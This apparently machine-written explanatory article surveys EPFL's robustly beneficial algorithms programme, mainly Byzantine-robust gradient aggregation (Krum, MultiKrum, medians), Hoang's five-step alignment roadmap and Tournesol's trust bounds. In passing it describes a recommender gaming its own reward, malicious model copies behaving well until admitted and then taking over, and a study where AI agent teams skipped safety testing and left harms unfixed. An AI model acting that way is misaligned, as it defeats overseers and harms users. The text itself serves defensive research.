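# Robustly beneficial algorithms: the search for mathematical guarantees that learning systems do no harm

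## Where the programme comes from and what a guarantee states

Robustly beneficial algorithms are algorithms that keep serving people's interests even when the code has a bug, the data are false, somebody attacks the system, its designers gave it the wrong objective, or the people it serves disagree about what they want. The name comes from a group of researchers around EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. They care mostly about systems that learn from data and act on a very large scale, above all the recommender systems that choose which videos and posts billions of people see. The group looks for theorems that bound the harm a learning system can do under stated conditions, whereas much work on the ethics of such systems consists of principles and audits.

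### From an open letter to a research programme

The terms "robust" and "beneficial" came into use together in 2015, when attendees of a conference on the future of AI helped draft a list of research priorities. Over 8,000 people signed an open letter based on the list. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) used "robust" in the strong sense that an AI system's benefits should be guaranteed. They divided the technical work into verification (proving that a system has certain formal properties), validity (ensuring that a system with those properties has no unwanted effects), security against manipulation, and human control once the system is running.

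The Lausanne work began with a more practical problem, which is that companies train large models on many machines at once and some of those machines fail. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) asked how training could succeed if some machines send arbitrary results. "Byzantine" is an old distributed-computing term from a puzzle about generals who must agree whether to attack a city, although one of them may be a traitor who sends the others conflicting messages. The four EPFL researchers proved that averaging, the usual way of combining results, fails against a single such machine, and they proposed a replacement called Krum. El Mahdi El Mhamdi did his doctorate in the laboratory of Rachid Guerraoui, another of the four.

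Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician and science communicator at EPFL, proposed a wider plan in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2018). It splits the task into five steps, from collecting data to acting, and lists the problems a robust system has to withstand: bugs, flawed models of the world, biased data, unforeseen side effects, attacks, situations unlike those in training, gaming of its own reward, and uncertainty about what is morally right. A reading group met regularly at EPFL to discuss such problems. It kept the Robustly Beneficial Wiki, written mainly by Hoang, El Mhamdi and Louis Faucon. The Robustly Beneficial podcast discussed one paper on AI ethics each week.

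In November 2019 Hoang and El Mhamdi launched a book for general readers, *Le fabuleux chantier* ("The fabulous endeavour"). They had meant to call it "AI kills", but dropped that title after asking for comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers objected that it would politicise the debate. In EPFL's article *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*, El Mhamdi complained that computer scientists hand the ethical questions to ethicists, who hand them back. He and Hoang responded in the book by restating those questions in computational terms.

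The group has since scattered, but most of its members were still active in 2026. El Mhamdi is now a professor at École Polytechnique. According to the school's *Strengthening international research in IA with an Alliance Visiting Professorship* (2026), he has projects on AI safety and on training language models with Micah Goldblum of Columbia University. He also co-authored the most recent result in the Byzantine line. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum, the variant of Krum that practitioners prefer, is robust. Hoang joined Télécom Paris as an assistant professor in 2026. He studies how malicious actors can corrupt recommenders and AI agents, and some of his research uses Tournesol, a nonprofit recommendation platform that he co-founded.

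Sébastien Rouault, who did his doctorate at EPFL on the security of machine learning, co-founded the company Calicarpa in 2023 to work on the same problems commercially, according to Swiss Cyber Storm's *Dr. Sébastien Rouault*. The profile site DeepEnrich lists Hoang as the other founder. Guerraoui has continued the work in Lausanne with new colleagues. Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot (2024) turned it into a textbook, and in April 2025 Guerraoui presented a security tool called ByzFL in a broadcast listed in the Avis d'experts archive.

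### How a system learns, on one machine or on many

In machine learning, a *model* is a function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. The model in a video recommender might take a description of a user and a video and estimate the chance that the user will watch the video to the end. The *loss* measures how far these estimates are from what users then do. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

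The *gradient* of the loss shows which way to change a model's parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter w and loss (w − 3)², which is smallest at w = 3. At w = 1 the loss is 4 and the gradient is 2(w − 3) = −4. *Gradient descent* subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameter. With a multiple of 0.1, w moves from 1 to 1.4, and the loss drops to 2.56. Further steps bring w as close to 3 as we like. A large model has billions of parameters, so its gradient is a vector with billions of entries. Its loss has many valleys of different depths, while the loss in this example has only one.

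Computing an exact gradient requires a pass through all the data. *Stochastic gradient descent* instead estimates the gradient at each step from a small random sample. The estimate is noisy but correct on average.

To spread the work over n machines, called workers, a central server sends them the current parameters. Each worker estimates the gradient from its own share of the data and returns a vector. The server merges the vectors V₁, …, Vₙ with an *aggregation rule* F and updates the parameters:

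x_{t+1} = x_t − γ_t · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Here x_t is the parameter vector in round t, and γ_t is the step size. When Blanchard and colleagues wrote, F was typically the average or a variant of it. In the one-parameter example, if nine of ten workers send the correct −4 and the tenth sends 1,000, the average is 96.4. This moves w from 1 to −8.64 and raises the loss from 4 to about 135.

The tenth worker is a *Byzantine participant*, meaning one that may send anything, whether through a fault or malice. An *honest participant* follows the procedure, though its data may be unusual. Participants need not be machines. In the Future of Life Institute interview *The Byzantine Generals' Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019), El Mhamdi described a video platform that derives its gradients from user actions such as liking a video, flagging it, or posting a comment that draws hundreds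 of replies. He argued that a dozen people with twenty hyperactive accounts could shift the average on a topic such as vaccination, much as a billionaire who walks into a room of poor academics makes the average person there a millionaire. He conceded that academics can only speculate about how real platforms weigh their users.

### The parts of a guarantee

A *guarantee* is a theorem that a stated property holds for every case in a stated class. Russell and colleagues gave the general form: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For learning systems, it helps to be more exact and state the property, the class of environments, the threat model and the quantifier separately. All four appear in the 2017 EPFL paper.

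The guarantee's *property* is that the aggregated vector points roughly along the true gradient, so the steps lead downhill. Its *class of environments* consists of training runs in synchronised rounds, where honest workers draw their samples independently from the same source. The requirement of a common source excludes, for instance, a group of hospitals with very different patients. The *threat model* is the set of assumptions about who may misbehave, how many they are, and what they can see and change. Here up to f of the n workers are Byzantine, with n greater than 2f + 2. They know the aggregation rule, see everyone else's vectors and can collude, but cannot tamper with the server.

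The *quantifier* specifies how often the property holds. In the 2017 paper, the vector points the right way on average, and training converges as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Bareilles and colleagues' bound on the aggregation error involves no probability. It holds for every possible set of input vectors, whichever n − f participants are honest. Most bounds in statistical learning theory hold with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ. Russell and colleagues saw little practical use for these bounds, since even in simple settings a meaningful one could require a prohibitive number of samples.

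Even with a proof, a system can do harm if the assumptions φ are false in the real world, if the requirement ψ is the wrong one, or if the software does not correctly implement the algorithm in the theorem. Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong requirement with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can satisfy the requirement by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. No proof can rule out such a mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

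A guarantee therefore differs from the evidence that usually accompanies an AI product. A test result covers only the cases that somebody tried. A benchmark score is a test result on a shared set of cases, which makes it useful for comparing systems. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it may draw on theorems, tests, operating procedures and expert judgment. Tests are easy to run and often informative, but Hoang gives two reasons not to rely on them alone. First, an algorithm that is right 99.9999% of the time still errs once in a million decisions, so a system that makes billions of decisions a day would make thousands of errors a day. Second, an attacker can choose to submit only inputs on which the algorithm fails.

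### One sentence, four theorems

Suppose a platform makes a billion recommendations a day, and one video, H, misleads parents into not vaccinating their children. An engineer reports that the recommender is safe because it does not promote H. Her report could be based on any of at least four different theorems.

She may mean *always*. A short program between the learned model and the screen deletes H from every list. The theorem is then that no list contains H, for any user, any query and any values of the model's parameters, even values that an attacker chose. The proof concerns only the short program, so it holds however bad the model is. *PCN-Rec* (2026) describes a recommender of this kind. A language model proposes a list along with a certificate of how the list meets certain rules, for example on the variety of genres, and ordinary deterministic code checks the rules without relying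 on the model's text. The weakness lies in the property proved, because a program that recognises H by its file identifier lets through a new upload of the same video and any other video with the same message.

To cover the message as well as the file, the engineer could freeze the recommender, draw m of its recommendations at random and have reviewers look for anything that discourages vaccination. If the true rate of such recommendations were p, the sample would be clean with probability (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). So if the rate exceeds ln(1/δ)/m, the probability of a clean sample is less than δ. If the reviewers find nothing, then for m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the bound on the rate is about 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 harmful recommendations a day. The 5% is the chance that the sample misleads the engineer, not the risk to the next viewer. The guarantee also assumes that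 future recommendations come from the same distribution as the sample, and anyone who uploads videos designed to exploit the model's blind spots will break that assumption.

A guarantee *on average* might cap the expected share of H among all recommendations at 0.001%. If H is spread evenly over two billion users, each sees very little of it. But if everyone receives the same number of recommendations, the cap also allows 20,000 users to see nothing but H. El Mhamdi worried about this kind of concentrated harm. In the 2019 interview, he spoke of a few malicious contributors getting a film recommender to offer the most depressed viewer a film liable to trigger suicide.

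The last possibility is a theorem about *the limit*. Users flag H, the platform retrains the model round after round, and the probability of promoting H tends to zero. Such a theorem can be true but useless, because without a rate of convergence it gives the engineer no bound on the probability this year. If the probability after t rounds is 1/log₁₀ t, it is still one in nine after a billion rounds. The engineer also needs to know where training converges. El Mhamdi said of his own early results that "convergence is not enough". They ensured that training would settle somewhere, but when the loss function has many local minima, an attacker can steer training into a bad one.

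The "always" theorem would imply the other three if all four concerned the same property under the same assumptions, but such theorems seldom do. In this example, "always" applies only to the narrowest property, which concerns a single file. The engineer who wants a guarantee for every video with H's message can get only a probabilistic one.

### Good enough to avoid catastrophe

H stands for a harm that the programme counts as catastrophic. Hoang's examples are increased polarisation, severe misinformation and major discrimination. He also imagines a YouTube recommender that suggests billions of anti-vaccine videos, after which vaccination falls and deadly diseases spread. In their book, El Mhamdi and Hoang go further and argue that recommenders already kill people as an unintended side effect of maximising attention, pointing to anti-vaccine content and the stigmatisation of minorities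 in Myanmar. They also discuss the control of AI systems and the prospect of human-level AI, which they gave a probability of at least 1% by 2025. They called this estimate very conservative and quite enough to justify extreme worry.

The programme uses *catastrophic outcome* to mean grave, large-scale harm to people caused by an algorithm's decisions. This includes mass misinformation spread by a system that does what its owners built it to do. It also includes loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system.

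El Mhamdi has given two arguments for putting both under one word. The first is a loose analogy. He told EPFL that people fear an AI nobody can switch off while millions of them already cannot switch off their smartphones, but a person who keeps scrolling is in a different position from an engineer whose machine prevents him from shutting it down. His argument about false data is better. Most researchers he talked to in 2019 thought that a superintelligent system would spot false data by definition. El Mhamdi changed sides about three times in three months and ended up disagreeing, because even a superintelligence has to finish learning in limited time and so will take shortcuts that a liar can exploit. If he is right, some of the theorems that protect a recommender from a troll farm remain relevant to far more capable systems.

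The definition is broad, but nobody has a formal measure of "severe misinformation" that could serve as ψ. The theorems therefore bound quantities within the algorithm, such as the distance between the aggregated vector and the honest average, or the influence of a single account. People still have to argue informally that bounding these quantities would avert a catastrophe.

Hoang considers it probably hopeless to work out ideally what people want, and asks only for a result good enough to avoid catastrophic outcomes. He accepts errors as long as there is a limit to how large they can be, and suggests that a system should measure its own confidence and ask for help when it is very unsure. He adds that a safety measure works only if it is used in the most powerful algorithms, so it must not reduce their performance much. For example, a recommender that shows no videos would satisfy all four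 of the engineer's theorems, but no platform would run it.

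## The roadmap: five steps from data to action

The theorems about video H each concerned one piece of a recommender, such as the filter that deletes a file. *A Roadmap for the Value-Loading Problem* (Hoang, 2018) covers the whole route from a platform's raw data to the video on a viewer's screen in five steps, each handled by a separate algorithm. The value-loading problem is how to encode moral values into an AI system. In his 2020 revision, Hoang renamed the task robust alignment. An algorithm is *aligned* if its goals match what people want.

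### Five jobs in one recommender

The last step is Alice, the algorithm that acts. On a video platform, Alice is the recommender. It learns by *reinforcement learning*, which means it tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. The other four algorithms compute that reward. Hoang gave each algorithm a first name, as cryptographers do, and the initials run in reverse alphabetical order. Erin (Steve in the 2018 version) collects data, Dave infers the state of the world, Charlie scores how desirable that state is, and Bob turns the scores into rewards for Alice. The Robustly Beneficial Wiki calls this the ABCDE roadmap.

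To deal with H, Erin needs records of who watched it, what they wrote afterwards and, ideally, whether they had their children vaccinated. The typical failure is false data, for instance when a troll farm posts thousands of grateful comments from invented parents. The open problem is *data certification*, giving each record an origin that others can verify. The wiki suggests blockchains, shared ledgers that are very hard to alter afterwards, as a possible tool. But certification wouldn't catch a false comment signed by a real parent, because it shows only where a record came from.

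Dave has to estimate things that nobody recorded, such as how many parents refused a vaccine because of H. The danger is a wrong estimate made with high confidence. Hoang suggests using a second algorithm to look for Dave's mistakes. He also suggests comparing Dave's answers with exact Bayesian inference, which weighs every hypothesis by its probability given the data, but the full calculation is infeasible. Dave must then pass on a *world description* that Charlie can use, and finding a good one is an open problem. A list of a billion viewing times is too raw for judging whether children are worse off, but a short summary may leave out the harm.

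Hoang distinguishes people's preferences from their *volitions*, meaning what they would want to want if they knew more and thought longer. Someone may prefer a cat video, for example, but wish they preferred mathematics. A worried parent may click on H at midnight and later wish that the platform had offered a paediatrician's video. Charlie fails if it bases its scores on such clicks. The open problem is *volition learning*, which means predicting what better-informed versions of people would choose, then combining the predictions through preference models and voting rules. A recommender would have to do this within milliseconds. Hoang expects that some of the results will repel the people whose volitions they represent. If so, users' objections will not reliably show whether Charlie is broken.

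Bob could set Alice's reward to the expected value of Charlie's score. Hoang thinks this is probably a bad idea, because Alice could then get more reward by corrupting the calculation than by doing good. Alice could do this without access to the code. For example, if flags from viewers lower the score, it can learn to show H only to people who never flag anything. Hoang proposes that Bob subtract something for the uncertainty Dave reports and add to the reward when Erin's data are reliable, so that Alice gains by improving the system that judges it. He calls this *programmed corrigibility*. "Corrigibility" usually means that a system lets people correct it, but here the reward would encourage Alice to make corrections. Hoang had no method for achieving this. One difficulty is that subtracting for *reported* uncertainty also rewards Alice for making Dave overconfident.

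Even with a perfect reward, Alice learns by trial and error, so some viewers get bad recommendations. A new upload of H may reach thousands of parents before the rewards teach Alice to stop recommending it. This is the problem of *safe exploration*. Hoang notes that a video on suicide methods may be harmless to most viewers, but that recommending it to some people in some contexts is unacceptable. Trials on the general public therefore reveal little about the viewers most at risk.

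No person supervises any of the five steps. Hoang regards people as a liability because they can be inattentive, drunk or open to blackmail. He also points out that a large recommender processes too much data for people to check. He leaves open whether Bob should be able to switch Alice off.

### Why each job needs many copies

If a single computer does Bob's job and crashes, Alice receives no reward. Hoang therefore wants many Bobs, as well as many Erins, Daves, Charlies and Alices. If Alice takes the median of the Bobs' rewards, the result stays within the range of the honest values as long as attackers control fewer than half of the Bobs. The Bobs must also sign their messages, or Alice could invent new Bobs that give infinite rewards. Copies help only if they fail independently, because a thousand Bobs running the same faulty program would produce a faulty median.

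Hoang's own platform, Tournesol, where volunteers compare YouTube videos, has not yet spread its data and computation over many contributors' devices. *Tournesol* (2021) lists this as a longer-term goal. In 2024 the platform was still computing its scores on a server with a four-core processor.

Running many copies also means adding new ones as better versions appear. A malicious copy can behave well until it is admitted, and enough malicious copies can take over. Hoang calls this the upgrade problem. He suggests publishing the new copies' code and testing it for back doors, or having many weaker algorithms supervise a stronger one.

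*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) deals with a version of the problem in which the newcomers are people. Solidago is the software that computes Tournesol's scores. Users with an email address from an institution that screens its members start with one unit of trust, the maximum, and any user can vouch for others. The software splits the vouching user's influence among the people they vouch for and five imaginary ones. A fully trusted user who vouches for one newcomer passes on 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.13 units. Vouching for a thousand fake accounts passes on just under 0.8 units in total. The paper proves that even if the fakes then vouch for one another, one user's vouches can create at most four units of trust, however many fakes there are. The theorem doesn't limit the number of infiltrators, so somebody who controls fifty fully trusted accounts could create up to 200 units.

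Hoang also considers how much of the alignment burden each algorithm should carry. Following the Bobs' rewards takes computing power, which a small company may not have. His intuition is that more influential algorithms should give those rewards more weight. But exempting small algorithms altogether would risk what he calls diffusion of responsibility, where many of them ignore safety because each has little effect on the world. A weak algorithm may also grow powerful later, so he suggests giving even basic ones a "seed" of alignment if they can improve themselves without limit.

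### Whether safe steps make a safe system

The argument for dividing the work this way assumes that a system is only as safe as its weakest part, that researchers can solve the parts separately, and that the solved parts combine into a safe whole. Hoang presents the last two assumptions as hopes. The wiki calls the subproblems "(hopefully) orthogonal", and in the 2020 roadmap he wrote that their solutions "might add up".

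The premise about the weakest part is, if anything, optimistic, because if each of five steps fails with probability at most 1%, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 5%. But a later step can sometimes make up for a failure in an earlier one. For example, a filter that deletes H works regardless of how Charlie scored it.

The parts are hard to solve separately because they form a loop. Alice's recommendations change what people watch and write, which changes the data Erin collects. A Dave that worked well on last year's records may therefore work less well on new records that Alice has shaped. The team that builds Charlie also cannot decide alone how accurate Charlie's scores need to be, since a small error matters much more if Alice optimises hard.

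Two guarantees of the form "if φ, then ψ" can be combined only if the first one's ψ implies the second one's φ. Suppose Erin guarantees that every record comes from the account that signed it, but Dave's theorem assumes that at most a tenth of the records are false. Both theorems may be correct, but together they imply nothing about H.

Hoang's EPFL colleagues Guerraoui, Gupta and others found a real case of this in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021), where they tried to combine two tools that the roadmap draws on. *Differential privacy* protects the people in the training data. Each worker adds random noise to its gradient, so that replacing one record changes the probability of any message by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. Byzantine-resilient aggregation limits the damage from false gradients,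 but the standard proof assumes that honest gradients differ little compared with their length. The noise breaks that assumption because workers add it for each of the model's d parameters, which spreads the honest gradients out in proportion to √d. False gradients can then go undetected among them.

Restoring the guarantee without tolerating fewer attackers requires the batch (the number of records behind each gradient) to grow in proportion to the square root of the number of parameters. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, that means batches of more than 5,000. The researchers also trained a model with only 69 parameters on eleven workers, five of them Byzantine. Batches of 50 were enough for either privacy or resilience alone, but achieving both required batches of 500.

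This analysis relied on a condition that is sufficient for resilience but may not be necessary. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, did without it and worked out what the combination must cost. With n workers holding m records each, f of them Byzantine, and heterogeneity G among the honest workers' data, the training error is at least of the order of

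d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

The first term comes from privacy alone and the last from resilience alone. The middle term appears only when a system has both, and it is smaller than the first whenever the model has more parameters than Byzantine workers, as large models do. So a system can have both properties with only a modest increase in error. The algorithm that achieves this for losses with a single valley needs an aggregation rule designed to account for the noise. With older rules, such as taking the median of each coordinate, the researchers' bound on the middle term is larger by a factor of d.

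Later work showed that the conflict depends on the assumptions made and on the level of privacy, but did not remove it. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) reduces the loss of accuracy by assuming that each pair of participants shares a secret random seed to coordinate their noise. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. Extra noise widens this gap in the worst case when privacy is weak, but narrows it when privacy is strong enough that attackers can no longer tell whether a particular record was in the training data.

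A combination can also fail even when every component meets its own specification. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal proof with two agents, each with one capability. Neither capability alone leads to a forbidden outcome, but under the example's rules the two together do. On a video platform, one program might infer which viewers have newborn babies and another might send personal messages. Together they can target new parents with H. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have long known about such attacks. Somebody therefore has to check the combined set of capabilities.

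In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) observed a related failure when AI agents built a news recommender. The agents had to keep misinformation to 5% of the top 50 articles and reach five million views, which was impossible with the articles available. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, made up of a project manager and eight coders who each handled one module. When a team built the recommender, the share of reliable articles was 12 to 17 percentage points lower for four of the five models tested and 3 points lower for the fifth, Claude Mythos Preview. But on a medical task, Claude Mythos Preview had the largest gap of all, about 59 points. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports the same general pattern across twelve tasks.

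Part of the cause was the diffusion of responsibility that Hoang had feared. Agents in teams tested the finished system less often and were less likely to fix the harm they found. These behaviours accounted for most of the gap on the medical task, but the link was weaker for the recommender. Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to combine a written safety specification with one agent who was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any file. The roadmap gives no one this job, although Bob's role comes closest.

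Solidago's designers chose all six of its modules, but even they could not get a guarantee for the whole system just by multiplying the separate bounds. One theorem caps the trust that a user can create by vouching at four units. Another caps the effect of a one-unit change in voting rights on a video's score at 0.1, before the score is converted to the scale that users see. Together, these do not guarantee that one user's vouches can move a score by at most 0.4, because the second theorem holds only if everybody's ratings stay fixed, and another module rescales the ratings by comparing them with those of up to a hundred very active users. An attacker among those users could affect the ratings as well as the voting rights. When Hoang and colleagues simulated the whole pipeline, tighter limits on influence protected the scores when many users were malicious, but looser limits made them more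 accurate when most users were honest.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that safety is a property only of a whole system in its context of use, including the people and organisations around it, and that claims about components made without that context are "merely technical artifice". This goes too far, because the limit on vouching holds wherever the algorithm runs as specified. But whether four extra units of trust do any harm depends on how many honest people have rated the video.

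### Safety that companies will pay for

Hoang expects companies and countries that are racing one another to drop any safety measure they find too burdensome, and he doubts that one country would stop while another carries on. He criticised methods for safe interruption for this reason, since they constrain how Alice learns. Most of the roadmap's safety work is instead in computing the reward, and a company could in principle use that reward with whichever learner performs best.

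Researchers should therefore state how much a guarantee would cost a company. In the 2021 experiment, for example, batches ten times as large meant about ten times as much computation per training step. The 2023 lower bound shows that no algorithm can cost much less under the same assumptions, so a company must either pay or find an assumption it can safely add, such as the shared seeds. Whether a company can afford a measure also depends on what its competitors have to pay, so a law that binds all of them would make costlier measures feasible.

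The adoption problem is worse for a chain than for a single algorithm. A platform that secures four of the five steps has made most of the effort, but a troll farm can still exploit the fifth. An easy fix for the weakest step may therefore be more useful than a much better theorem about a step that already works.

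## Training when some machines send false results

Each algorithm on the roadmap has to learn from data. The EPFL group's oldest theorems show how to protect this stage when training is spread over many machines. As before, a server merges the gradients of n workers, up to f of which are Byzantine. The server is given f but not which workers are Byzantine. If a worker sends nothing, Blanchard and colleagues count its gradient as the zero vector.

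### Why no weighted average is safe

In the earlier one-parameter example, a worker that sent 1,000 turned a good step into a harmful one. A worker that sees everyone else's vectors can go further and dictate the result exactly. Suppose the server computes a weighted sum λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ in which no weight is zero, and worker n wants the sum to equal some vector U. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

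The other workers' terms cancel, leaving the server with U. The ordinary average is the case where every weight is 1/n. Other weights don't help unless the worker sending false results has weight zero, and setting that weight to zero requires identifying that worker.

The server could instead return the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This works against one Byzantine worker but not against two, because one can move the centre of the group far from the honest vectors while the other submits a vector near the new centre. The server could also examine every group of n − f vectors and keep the most compact one, but Blanchard and colleagues rejected this because it takes too much computation. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, there are about 17 trillion groups to examine.

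### Krum and its rivals on five numbers

Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, combines the two ideas. It judges each vector only by its nearest neighbours, so remote vectors have no influence on the score of a good one. The server

1. finds the n − f − 2 other vectors closest to each vector,
2. adds up the squared distances to them, which gives the vector's score, and
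3. returns the vector with the lowest score.

Suppose five workers send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 and 100, and f = 1. Each number then has 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 neighbours.

| Number | Two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 100 | 1.3 and 1.1 | about 19,523 |

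Krum returns 1.0. The mean of all five numbers is 20.86, and the mean of the four honest ones is 1.075.

A Byzantine vector can still be selected, and most of the 2017 proof deals with that case. Its score must then be no higher than any honest vector's. At least n − 2f − 2 of its neighbours are honest, so it has to lie close to some honest vectors. How close depends on the honest scores, which the attackers can't inflate because every honest vector has more non-neighbours than there are Byzantine vectors. At least one of those non-neighbours is therefore honest, and it lies farther away than all the neighbours. The argument needs at least one honest neighbour, so it requires 2f + 2 < n.

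Other rules rely on older ideas from statistics. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each parameter separately, here 1.1. The *trimmed mean* drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, which gives about 1.13. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total unsquared distance to all the vectors. With one parameter it is the ordinary median, but with more parameters it has no general formula, so the server has to approximate it.

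All these rules waste some of the honest workers' computation, and Krum wastes the most because it uses only one vector. *MultiKrum* averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. With m = 4, it returns 1.075, exactly the mean of the honest workers' vectors.

### From a rough direction to a single number

To compare such rules, researchers first had to agree on what makes one robust. Blanchard and colleagues required the merged vector F to point roughly along the true gradient g on average:

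⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is the scalar product, which is positive when the angle between two vectors is less than 90°, and α limits this angle. A second condition limits how often F can be very long. They called a rule that meets both conditions *(α, f)-resilient*.

Krum meets this definition only if honest gradients are accurate. For 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, the formula in the proof requires the typical error of an honest gradient to be less than about 5% of the true gradient's length. Workers can reduce the error by using more data per gradient, but reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. As training approaches a minimum, the true gradient shrinks towards zero, but the noise may not shrink. The convergence theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat, and inside that region the Byzantine workers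 can exploit the noise.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, took probability out of the definition. A rule is *(f, κ)-robust* if, for every list of n vectors and every possible honest set S of n − f of them, the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of S is at most κ times the variance within S. But if κ = 7 satisfies the definition, so does κ = 80, so two papers can give different values for one rule and both be right. Bareilles and colleagues therefore defined the *robustness coefficient* as the smallest value that works:

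κ*(F) = sup ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² / ( (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² )

Here x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S, and "sup" means the largest value over all lists of vectors and all sets S, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest. The sup excludes cases where all vectors in S are equal and the rule returns their common value.

No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). Suppose n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1. If those who sent 1 are the liars, the honest workers agree completely, and a rule with a finite coefficient has to return 0. But the server would receive the same numbers if the f workers who sent 1 were honest and f of the others were lying. The honest average would then be f/(n − f) and the honest variance f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The rule would still return 0, making a squared error of f/(n − 2f) times that variance. With 10 liars among 100 workers,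 the minimum coefficient is 0.125. As f approaches n/2, the minimum grows without bound, so no rule in this framework tolerates liars who make up half of the workers.

Krum's coefficient stays well above this limit even when few workers are Byzantine. Bareilles and colleagues proved that it is at most (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f). The first factor is about 5.83, compared with 6 in the best earlier bound. They also showed that, for even n, the coefficient is at least (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2). In their example with 100 workers, 49 honest workers send 1, 41 honest workers send 0, and the 10 Byzantine workers also send 0. Krum can output only 0 or 1 here, and both it and the two medians output 0, although the honest average is 0.54.

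For MultiKrum, the 2017 paper sketched a proof only for a slow version that reruns Krum after removing each winner. It left open whether the server could compute the scores once and take the best m, and this faster version is the one Bareilles and colleagues proved robust. When MultiKrum averages n − f vectors, they found

κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · ( √((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f) )²

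and, if n > 3f, κ* ≥ 4f/(n − 2f). As the share of liars falls to zero, the upper bound approaches 1, while Krum's approaches 5.83. With few liars, MultiKrum has to average at least 17% or so of the vectors before its bound improves on Krum's.

The table compares the rules for 100 workers. The ranges in the last column are for the case where 10 of them send false results, and those for the geometric median and the trimmed mean use constants from *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025). The computation estimates leave out constant factors, and d is the number of parameters.

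| Rule | Server's work per round | Liars tolerated among 100 | Robustness coefficient with 10 liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | nd | 0 | infinite |
| Krum | n²d | 49 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| MultiKrum, m = n − f | n²d | 49 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | nd | 49 | 1.2 or more |
| Geometric median, to precision ε | nd + d/ε² | 49 | 1.2 to 5.1 |
| Trimmed mean | nd log n | 49 | 0.13 to 0.84 |

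The trimmed mean is therefore provably better in the worst case than Krum and both medians, and it takes less computation than Krum. The ranges for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, so these bounds don't prove that MultiKrum has the smaller coefficient. The 2026 version of Krum counts one more neighbour than the original, and it returns 1.1 instead of 1.0 on the five numbers above.

The coefficient matters because it carries over to training. If workers compute exact gradients on their own data, Allouah and colleagues proved that after T rounds the server has found parameters at which

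‖gradient‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L · (initial excess loss)/T

The constant L limits how fast the gradient can change. The second term vanishes as T grows. The first is an error floor caused by disagreement among honest workers, which G measures, and it shrinks in proportion to κ. If all honest workers have the same data, G is zero and training approaches a point where the gradient vanishes, though this may still be a poor local minimum or a saddle point.

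Splits like 49 against 41 also occur when every machine is honest. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 16 honest machines. Half of the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and each further digit was half as common as the one before. Gradients from images of the same digit are similar, so Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median stayed close to the gradients from the two most common digits and ignored the other eight. The two medians reached at most 75% accuracy, which is the share of images showing those two digits. The trimmed mean, which keeps some of the unusual gradients, was not limited in this way.

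### Small deviations hidden in honest noise

A worker that sends 100 when the others send numbers near 1 is easy to exclude. The early theorems were weak against false results close to the honest ones. They covered such results, since a Byzantine worker may send anything, but only if the noise in honest workers' gradients was small compared with the gradient itself. In real training, each gradient comes from a small random sample, and the noise is often larger than the theorems allow.

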